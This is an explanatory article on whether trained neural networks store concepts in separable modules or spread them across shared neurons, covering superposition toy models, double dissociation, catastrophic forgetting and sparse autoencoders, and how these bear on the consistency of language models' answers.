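# Modular and distributed representations of concepts in trained neural networks, and whether they keep a model's answers consistent

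## What it means to store a concept in one part of a network or across many

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units joined by connections of varying strength. Training gradually adjusts those strengths over an enormous number of examples until the network's outputs are useful. What the network learns about bananas or long division is stored somewhere in the connections, but nobody chooses where. A concept or skill might have its own part of the network, which researchers call modular storage, or it might be spread across parts that also serve many other concepts, which they call distributed storage. Anyone who wants to delete a dangerous skill from a model or correct a mistaken fact needs to know which arrangement the model has. The arrangement may also affect whether a language model contradicts itself when someone rewords a question, as these models sometimes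 do.

### Neurons, layers and transformers

A neuron in a neural network computes a single number, called its activation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with the input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes in the outputs of the layer before. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is its activation vector. The vector for a layer of two neurons is a point on a plane, and the same geometry holds for a layer of several thousand, although nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions.

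Today's large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and the model uses the last layer's output to assign a probability to every possible next token. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, at the word "it", a head can give weight to an earlier noun and copy information from that noun's vector. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by another table to restore the original length. Heads and blocks add their results to the vector they received, so the vector at each position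 is a running sum.

In work on language models, "neuron" usually means one entry in the longer list of numbers inside a feed-forward block. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons of this kind that models use for grammar and arithmetic.

### Local, distributed and modular storage

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called a representation local if the network has one unit for each thing it represents. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. A thousand neurons that all responded only to bananas would not make a distributed representation, because each would take part in the pattern for only one thing.

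Sharing units can make a representation more accurate. Suppose a network uses *n* on/off units to record the position of a dot on a plane. If each unit covers a small, separate zone, accuracy grows only with the square root of *n*. If each covers a large circle that overlaps many others, the dot switches on many units and must lie where their circles overlap, so accuracy grows with *n* times the circles' radius *r*. In *k* dimensions, accuracy grows with the *k*th root of *n* for separate zones and with *n·r*^(*k*−1) for overlapping ones, so in six dimensions doubling the radius of the overlapping zones makes the record 32 times as accurate. Hinton and colleagues noted that this works only when few dots are present at once, because many dots switch on so many units that different arrangements cannot be told apart. Modern accounts of superposition, the storage of more features than a layer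 has dimensions, include the same condition.

Sharing units also affects learning. When a distributed network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training slightly changes many of the connections through which the chimpanzee pattern has its effects. The gorilla pattern uses many of the same units, so the network becomes more likely to answer that gorillas like onions too. In a local scheme, the gorilla unit would stay the same, and a separate process would have to apply the fact to gorillas. The spillover in a distributed network is helpful for similar concepts, such as apes, but harmful for unrelated ones, where it is called interference.

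A module in a trained network is a part that can be disabled so that one function fails while others survive. The part may be a set of neurons, a set of weights, or a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the space of activation vectors that need not line up with single neurons. Whether functions can be separated in this way is a different question from how many neurons carry a concept. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have often confused the two questions, finding neurons that respond to a mixture of things and concluding that the network has no modules. Two independent functions can each involve every neuron in a layer and remain separable, but a distributed representation may also contain no subspace that serves only one function.

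Hinton and colleagues had already warned against treating modular and distributed representations as opposites. They expected separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module, an arrangement they described as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Their chapter belonged to connectionism, the 1980s movement that modelled the mind with networks of simple units. Three years earlier, the philosopher Jerry Fodor had set the terms for discussing modularity in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor listed nine marks of a mental module, including speed, a restricted subject matter and characteristic patterns of breakdown. The most important to him was encapsulation, which means that the module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's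 *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Fodor thought perception and language were modular in this sense and reasoning was not, while later theorists such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers extended modules to the whole mind. Research on artificial networks has mostly kept only one of the nine marks, the pattern of breakdown, so calling part of a language model a "module" claims much less than Fodor meant by the word.

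### Concepts, facts and skills

The natural place to look for a concept such as *banana* is in the network's activations, where some pattern should appear when the text is about bananas and be absent when it is not. That bananas are yellow is a fact, and a network could have good patterns for *banana* and *yellow* but still lack the fact, because the fact consists in one pattern leading to the other. Hinton and colleagues held that such links lie in the connection strengths. On their account, a pattern that is not currently active exists nowhere in the network, but the connections allow the network to produce it again. Storing a fact therefore means setting the weights so that the right pattern follows its cue.

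Arithmetic is a skill, a procedure that has to work on combinations of numbers the network has never seen. A search for it needs many problems in several forms, because a group of neurons that handled only digits might just recognize digits and have little to do with arithmetic. Han and colleagues therefore posed subtraction problems both in figures and in words, pairing "132 - 129 =" with a version beginning "One hundred thirty-two minus". Results for one kind of target may not hold for another. For example, a model might have a separable part for arithmetic as a whole but none for the fact that seven times eight is fifty-six.

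### Two neurons, two concepts

A layer of two neurons is enough to show how a concept can be spread out and separable at once. Let concept A lie along the direction (1, 1)/√2, and concept B along (1, −1)/√2. Dividing by √2 gives each direction a length of one, and the two stand at right angles. Now take an input in which A is present with strength 2 and B with strength 1. The activation vector is the sum

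2 · (1, 1)/√2 + 1 · (1, −1)/√2 ≈ (2.12, 0.71).

Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of a concept's direction and adding the products gives the concept's strength. The result is (2.12 + 0.71)/√2 = 2 for A and (2.12 − 0.71)/√2 = 1 for B, the same strengths that went in. Both neurons help represent both concepts.

The difference shows when researchers disable, or ablate, a neuron or a direction. They can ablate a neuron by setting its activation to zero, and a direction by subtracting the part of the activation vector that lies along it.

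| What is disabled | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2.12, 0.71) | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (0, 0.71) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | (2.12, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Direction A | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 1 |
| Direction B | (1.41, 1.41) | 2 | 0 |

Silencing neuron 1 damages both concepts and reverses the sign of B, so a later layer would process B as its opposite. Silencing neuron 2 weakens A and increases B. Removing the A direction, however, eliminates A and leaves B at exactly 1, and removing the B direction does the reverse. An experimenter who could only silence neurons would wrongly conclude that A and B can't be separated.

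Saha and colleagues do the same thing on a larger scale. They multiply the activation vector by a matrix that rotates it into new coordinates, set some of those coordinates to zero, and rotate back. In the toy case, the rotated vector is (2, 1), with one coordinate per concept. In a trained network, researchers have to find the rotation themselves, which takes most of the effort.

Removing A leaves B's reading intact only because the two directions are at right angles. If B lay along (1, 0) instead, the directions would overlap, and subtracting everything along A would cut B's reading in half. The example also shows only that B can still be read from the vector. Later layers may not use it, so a real test must also check whether the network still answers the questions that depend on B.

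### Double dissociation

Researchers have long used that test to study brain damage. In the textbook case, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses as its prototype, patients with damage to Broca's area have trouble producing speech, while patients with damage to Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern a double dissociation in 1955. Damage to part A impairs function 1 and spares function 2, and damage to part B does the reverse.

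Finding that damage impairs one ability but not another is much weaker evidence than also finding damage that does the reverse. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), describes Teuber's reasoning. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell shapes apart by sight but not by touch. Perhaps sight is just more fragile, though, and would suffer first from any injury. The same worry applies to a language model that can no longer do long division but can still spell after someone silences a thousand neurons, since division may simply be harder. If silencing a different thousand neurons impairs spelling but not division, a difference in fragility can no longer explain both results.

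A neuron's preference for one kind of input, which researchers call selectivity, is even weaker evidence. It shows that the neuron is active when, say, French text comes in, but not that the network needs the neuron to handle French. Damaging the neuron tests that need directly, which is why lesion studies kept their authority after brain imaging arrived, as *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* points out. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) contrasts two results on neurons in language models that respond mainly to one language. Tang and colleagues found in 2024 that deactivating such neurons degraded performance in that language, but when Le and Li intervened on neurons chosen by the same method in 2026, their score for language-specific effects was close to zero. A lack of selectivity can also mislead. In the two-neuron layer, neither neuron belongs to A or to B,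 yet A and B can be separated perfectly.

Double dissociation is still not proof of separate modules. Davies argues that Teuber's phrase "conclusive proof" was too strong, because the inference is only to the best available explanation, and others may exist. Studies of artificial networks have supplied some of these other explanations. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Commentary on Thomas*, describe a network that David Plaut trained in 1995 to get from the spelling of words to their meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones and so relied more on one set of connections. Cutting that set hurt performance on concrete words more, and cutting another set hurt performance on abstract words more, although the network had no module for either kind of word. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network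 with a single mechanism and attributed them to chance, as the extremes of an ordinary bell curve of performance.

Chance is the easier of these problems to deal with in a language model. An experimenter can damage the same model thousands of times, which no neurologist can do with a patient, and compare each result with random damage of the same size. Plaut's case is harder because the effect is real and repeatable. The size of the two losses helps here, since a function that fails almost completely while a related one is almost unaffected is better evidence of a module than a smaller difference between the two.

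### Consistency and accuracy

Whether modules keep a model from contradicting itself depends on what counts as a contradiction. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the research and found no agreed definition of consistency. A broad definition is useful here: a model is consistent if it gives compatible answers to questions whose answers are the same or logically linked. This covers reworded questions, a statement and its negation, and chains in which two answers together imply a third. Compatible answers need not be identical. For example, a model that says on one occasion that someone was born in Paris and on another that they were born in France has not contradicted itself.

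A model's answers can be consistent without being true. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) measured both. They gave models pairs of sentences such as "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on", each with a blank to fill, and counted how often the two answers agreed. For comparison, they tested a rule that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for that type of question. The rule was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. BERT-large, a transformer from that period that fills in missing words, was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate. It gave the right answer under every wording for only 29.5% of the facts.

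Real models can behave rather like the rule. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) asked Gemma 2, a small Google model, 200 medical examination questions in five wordings each. On 77 of them, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. Rewording can also turn a model's correct answers into wrong ones. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on reworded questions from six benchmarks. Scores fell significantly, although the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. A model that stored each fact in exactly one place, and used that place however the question was worded, would not lose accuracy in this way, but it would repeat a mistaken fact as consistently as a correct one.

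## Why training might pack concepts together or pull them apart

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. Concepts tend to share directions or separate depending on which lowers the loss more, although the random starting weights also affect the result. Theorists have worked out conditions for each outcome, mostly in networks small enough to solve on paper or to train thousands of times.

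### A layer with too little room

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and restore it on the other side. The input *x* lists *n* feature values, and the hidden layer *h* has only *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*:

*h* = *Wx*

*x̂* = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*)

*W* is a table of weights with one column per feature, and the column *Wᵢ* is the direction that stands for feature *i* in the hidden layer. Multiplying *h* by *Wᵀ* reads each feature back along its own direction, as in the two-neuron example. The biases *b* are constants that shift each reading up or down, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature is absent from an input with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss adds up the squared errors, weighted by an importance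 *Iᵢ* that sets how much mistakes about feature *i* count:

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *Iᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)²

If the network has no ReLU, its loss behaves roughly like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ *Iᵢ*(1 − ‖*Wᵢ*‖²)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *Iⱼ*(*Wᵢ*·*Wⱼ*)²

The first term shrinks as more features get a direction of full length. The second, interference, grows as the directions overlap. Without the ReLU, the benefit of representing an extra feature never exceeds the interference it causes, so the network keeps the *m* most important features at right angles and drops the rest. The ReLU removes some of this interference. When only one feature is present, any direction that points partly away from it gives a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into zero, the correct answer.

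Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, it stored only the two most important ones. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, uses a smaller case to show why rarity matters. It considers two on/off features in a single dimension, each present with probability *p*. If the features point in opposite directions, the hidden value is *x*₁ − *x*₂, and a ReLU reads both correctly unless both are present, in which case they cancel out and seem absent. The expected error is 2*p*². Storing one feature perfectly and treating the other as always absent gives an error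 of *p*. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever *p* is below one half, and at *p* = 0.01 the error is 50 times smaller.

### Five features in a plane

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. The overlap between two unit-length directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. Features A to E are in order around the circle. The readings before the ReLU are as follows.

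| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only A is present, the ReLU removes the two negative readings but leaves small positive readings for B and E. A negative bias can remove those too, but it also weakens A's reading. The trained networks used a slight negative bias and lengthened the directions to compensate.

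The last row shows a worse failure. A and C together produce exactly the same hidden vector as B alone at strength 0.62, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases. Five directions in a plane must overlap, so rearranging them would not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues give the minimum total of squared overlaps for *n* vectors of length one in *m* dimensions as *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m*, which is 7.5 here, and the pentagon already achieves this minimum.

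How much the failure matters depends on how often it occurs. If each of the five features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 5% of inputs contain at least one feature but only 0.1% contain two or more. The network therefore represents all five features with occasional confusion, while a network without overlaps would represent two perfectly and miss the other three. Many features of text are much rarer than 1%. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence, who probably account for fewer than one token in a million.

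Real features do not occur independently. The toy networks tended to put features that occur together at right angles and features that never occur together in opposite directions. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a ten-dimensional network on two sets of ten features, where the features within each set always appeared together. The directions within each set came out nearly perpendicular, and ten perpendicular directions fill a ten-dimensional layer. Each set therefore used the whole layer, and removing any part of it would have damaged both sets. If language models behaved the same way, the overlap would be greatest between subjects that seldom appear together, such as French cookery and computer code, which is where one might expect a boundary between modules.

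### How many directions fit

Concepts packed into a large layer overlap less than a two-dimensional picture suggests. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap of two random directions is a sum of *m* small products, about half of them negative. These mostly cancel, leaving an overlap of around 1/√*m*, or about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

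Larger overlaps become exponentially unlikely as *m* grows, so one can choose about *e*^(*mε*²/4) directions at random before expecting any pair to overlap by more than *ε*. With *ε* = 0.1, that guarantees room for about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions. Doubling the dimension to 8,192 squares the number, to about 780 million.

Small overlaps still add up when many features are present at once. Shi and colleagues report that if one fixed set of weights is used to read every combination of *k* present features, the width must grow almost with the square of *k*. With a procedure that searches for the sparsest explanation of each vector, the width needs to grow only in proportion to *k*, apart from a logarithmic factor. A transformer layer multiplies by fixed weights and applies a simple nonlinearity, so it is probably closer to the first case.

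### When neurons are special directions

In the toy model so far, no neuron in the hidden layer has a special role. Rotating all the feature directions together, by replacing *W* with *OW* for some rotation *O*, leaves *WᵀW* unchanged, so the network gives the same outputs. Training therefore does not favor one rotation over another, and singling out individual neurons in such a layer is arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues say the same of the running sum that passes through a transformer's layers.

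A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately removes that freedom to rotate. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the same vector by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The axes therefore matter, and a feature that lies along one of them passes through the nonlinearity without affecting the others. The neurons inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks define axes of this kind.

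Special axes make features more likely to line up with neurons but do not guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a layer of 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, a task that requires the nonlinearity. Each neuron served one feature when the features were always present, and many when each feature was present one time in a thousand. At frequencies in between, the layer contained neurons of both kinds. The choice of nonlinearity also matters, as Saha and colleagues found in recurrent networks, which process their input step by step.

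A polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things, is therefore not proof of superposition. The features may be perpendicular to each other but not aligned with individual neurons, or they may share a neuron by accident. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Lecomte and co-workers found such accidents in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. The random starting weights had placed several features on one neuron, and training left them there.

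### Interference in processing and in learning

The confusion between A and C arises while the network processes an input, but shared storage can also cause damage during learning. In the classic demonstration, from 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a network the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, such as 1 + 6, until it got them all right. They then taught it the sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts that the network's score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs, by contrast, forget the first one gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's sudden loss catastrophic interference, and the review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that deep networks still suffer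 from it.

The cause is the same overlap that distorts the readings. Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector by a table of weights, and its output for the training vector *h*_A has an error *e*. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights by −*η e h*_Aᵀ, where *η* is the step size. This changes the layer's output for another vector *h*_C by −*η e* (*h*_A·*h*_C). In the pentagon, a step that moves the response to A by one unit also moves the response to B by 0.31 and the response to C by −0.81. If the vectors were perpendicular, the step would change only the response to A.

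Rarity gives less protection here, because training on A can harm C even if the two never occur together, and the damage shows whenever C next comes up. But the same spillover lets a network apply what it has learned about chimpanzees to gorillas. French describes a decade of remedies, nearly all of which reduced overlap, for instance by letting only a few hidden neurons respond to each pattern. When this sparse coding reduced forgetting in structured domains such as language, the networks also became worse at generalizing to new examples and telling patterns apart.

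The case for modules is that two functions using separate neurons can't distort each other while both are running, and training one doesn't change the other's weights. Perpendicular subspaces that share neurons give the same protection in a linear layer. They give less in a layer with a ReLU, because activity from one function can push a shared neuron's input below zero and block the other's signal.

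Training may not produce modules even if they would be useful. When a network learns the twos after the ones, the loss measures only errors on the twos, so the network isn't penalized for forgetting the ones. When the two sets are mixed, the loss measures errors on both, but interference does much less damage because the network keeps practicing each set and correcting the errors that learning the other introduced. French describes a similar contrast in rats. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8 had to relearn the first interval from scratch, while rats that learned both together could switch back quickly. Language models train mostly on mixed text, so the pressure to separate functions should be weaker than McCloskey and Cohen's result suggests, although later training on a narrow subject can still cause forgetting.

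### When separate neurons cost less

Limiting the energy neurons use can also separate concepts. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) analyses networks whose neurons, like those in brains, cannot have negative activity and use more energy the more active they are. It proves exactly when the arrangement that uses the least energy gives each neuron a single variable.

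Suppose two uncorrelated variables average zero and can each fall as low as −1. A neuron that represents one of them must add a constant of 1 to avoid going below zero. The penalty for a constant is its square, so two separate neurons have a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. A mixed neuron that adds the variables together needs a constant of 2 if both can reach their minimum at once, and its penalty is 4, so separate neurons are better. If the two are never low together and their sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron's penalty is only 1.44, and mixing is better. (The other penalties cancel out in this simple case.) The best arrangement therefore depends on whether the extreme values of the variables can occur together. Dorrell and colleagues built one dataset in which deleting a single point changed the best arrangement from separate to mixed.

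The same tendency appeared in networks too complicated for the proof to cover. One network had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel, and where in the region it was. When the training data included every combination of region and position, the hidden neurons separated the two variables. Leaving out combinations of extreme values made the neurons mix the two variables, but leaving out the combinations along the diagonal did not. The separation also disappeared without the penalties for activity and large weights.

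Han and colleagues report separate groups of neurons for language and several kinds of reasoning in large language models, but point out that the loss normally used to train these models doesn't penalize the number of active neurons. Dorrell and colleagues' theorem therefore can't directly explain that separation. Elhage and colleagues found that penalizing hidden activity removed superposition from their toy networks but raised the loss. They also predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, because unused neurons in these models require almost no computation. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

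### Scaling laws

The strongest link between the toy model and real language models concerns neural scaling laws, the predictable fall in a model's loss as the model grows. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy networks with weak and strong superposition. Under weak superposition, the loss came from features the network had dropped, so how fast the loss fell as the network grew depended on how common those features were. Under strong superposition, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from overlaps between them. Squared overlaps shrink as 1/*m*, so doubling the width *m* halved the loss across a wide range of feature frequencies. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) has since generalized this theory.

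Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell in proportion to 1/width^(0.91 ± 0.04), close to the predicted 1/width. The match is suggestive, but Shi and colleagues note that the analysis treats each token as a feature and measures overlaps only in the final weight table, which turns vectors into token probabilities. It therefore provides little evidence about how the intermediate layers store concepts. Liu and colleagues also mention a rival theory, in which loss falls as 1/width because many noisy parts do the same job and their errors average out, but they think this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

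### Computing with packed features

A network must also combine its features into new ones, for example by detecting that a text is both in French and about law. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 design by Hänni and co-workers that does this for every pair of features, using neurons shared among many pairs. Each neuron receives a random selection of features and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only when at least two of them are present. A later layer detects whether features A and B are both present by averaging the neurons connected to both. Other pairs also activate some of these neurons, but rarely enough that the average remains reliable.

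The design proves that such sharing is possible, but only in impractically large networks, because the required width includes the eighth power of a logarithm, a factor of about 25 billion for a million features. In 2024 Adler and Shavit showed that a layer of width *m* can store exponentially many features in *m*, but a network of fixed depth and precision can compute only about *m*²/log *m* new ones if it must be able to perform any task in certain families. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from this gap that models probably face strong pressure to fit their computations into as few neurons as possible.

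Sharing also changes how errors are distributed. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied one layer that computes logical combinations of packed features. They found that making every output correct with high probability can take fewer dimensions than bringing the average number of errors close to zero. Because the outputs depend on shared readings, a rare case can make many of them wrong at once, which raises the average.

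Whether training leads a network to share neurons across functions seems to depend on the loss. Shi and colleagues trace a dispute that began in 2025, when Braun and co-workers reported that a network with 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 simple functions. Bhagat and co-workers then found that the advantage disappeared once they removed an unintended mixing of inputs from the task. In a cleaner version of the task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a network trained on squared errors computed only half the functions. When they trained on the fourth power of the errors, which gives large errors more weight, each function used five to seven neurons and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 functions. Language models are trained with a different loss, so neither result applies to them directly.

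### From the best arrangement to the actual one

These results show that packing and separation can each be the best arrangement under stated conditions. Predicting which one a particular language model has reached would require knowing the model's features, how often they occur and which of them occur together. Nobody has this information for a large model. Sparse autoencoders, which the next section explains, are meant to estimate it.

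Training might not find the best arrangement of concepts. Elhage and colleagues saw toy networks get stuck in worse arrangements. In one experiment, they trained 1,000 networks with five hidden neurons for each setting and showed only the best. A large language model usually comes from a single training run, with no others to choose from.

The two arrangements can also coexist, much as Hinton and colleagues expected. A model could pack its features tightly within each of several orthogonal subspaces.

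## Observing what neurons and features respond to

The simplest way to look for a concept in a trained network is to feed the network text or images and record which neurons become active. A neuron that responded only to bananas would suggest local storage, and a group of neurons active only during arithmetic would suggest a module. Early studies found neurons that closely matched recognizable concepts, but researchers later found others that each responded to seemingly unrelated things.

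### Neurons with several meanings

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In 2023, Bricken and co-workers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer transformer on a 14-point interpretability scale. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, gives both figures in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026.

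Most researchers blamed superposition. On that view, the meaningful units are directions, which researchers have to find before they can study how the model uses them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find the directions from recorded activations. Researchers run a language model on a large body of text, save the activation vectors from one layer, and train the autoencoder to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a long learned list, called a dictionary. For an activation vector *h*, the autoencoder computes

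*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the table *E* works like a neuron that detects one feature, with a bias from *b*. The list *z* holds one strength per feature, and the ReLU sets most of them to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, then adds the results and a constant *c* to get *ĥ*, a reconstruction of *h*.

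Training reduces the average of the loss

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *zᵢ*

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, and *λ* sets how much accuracy to give up for a sparser description. The columns of *D* need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries of *z*.

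In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders at a typical scale on Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. Their dictionaries contained 73,728 features, 32 times as many, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. Training each autoencoder on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one chip. Once an autoencoder is trained, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label such as "legal language".

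Even with a dictionary that lists every feature's direction correctly, the method can misidentify which features are active. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, A and C together, each at strength 1, produce the same vector as B alone at strength 0.62. The penalty is 2*λ* for describing the vector as A plus C but only 0.62*λ* for describing it as B, so the loss favors B even when A and C are the active features.

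In 2023, Bricken and co-workers showed that the method produced readable features in their one-layer transformer, and in 2024 Templeton and co-workers extended it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), Bricken's group conjectured that a large enough dictionary might list the model's "true features". The group's own results already posed a difficulty for this idea. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, but in a larger dictionary that feature split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

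### Whether the features belong to the model

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, by inserting features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some insertions improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others made it worse because they duplicated information it already had. They then trained another autoencoder on a dictionary's own directions and found that many were combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Whether GPT-2 appears to store Einstein along one direction or several therefore depends on the size of the dictionary.

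The sparsity penalty helps explain this. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that represents three colors and three shapes. Suppose the directions for *blue* and *square* are perpendicular and an input has both properties at strength 1. Separate entries for blue and square have a total strength of 2. A single "blue square" entry, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same vector at a strength of √2 (about 1.41). If the dictionary has room for nine entries, the loss is lower with one for each combination than with six for the individual colors and shapes, even if the model treats color and shape separately.

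The same arithmetic can leave gaps in a feature, an effect called absorption. A feature for words that start with S should be active on "short". But if the dictionary also has an entry for "short", that entry can include the starts-with-S direction, and the general feature can stay inactive without any loss of accuracy. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a kind of splitting, in which the general feature comes to mean "starts with S and has no entry of its own". Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Splitting can also remove the general feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, although punctuation in general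 may be the category that matters to the model.

Small dictionaries instead tend to merge features that often occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, reconstruction cannot separate them without further assumptions. Shi and colleagues add that the model may have merged the features too. In that case the dictionary describes the model correctly, even though it doesn't match the researchers' list of separate concepts.

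Korznikov and colleagues tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with about 20 present in each vector and some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features found were among the most common. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right features, especially the rare ones.

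They also compared ordinary autoencoders on real language models with versions that kept some weights random or close to random. The restricted versions scored almost as well for how easily their features could be labeled (0.87 against 0.90) and for how well single features matched known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly better in edits to specific facts (0.73 against 0.72). One of these versions could still learn a lot, because each direction could turn up to about 37° from its random starting point, which leaves considerable freedom in 2,304 dimensions. The comparison shows that a readable label is not enough to identify one of the model's own units, though it doesn't prove that trained dictionaries are meaningless.

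### The return to neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original network's neurons had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% of the new network's were. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated positive and negative activations of each neuron separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures had grown out of a single meaning. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on how weak an activation is counted and on what is regarded as a single job.

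*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

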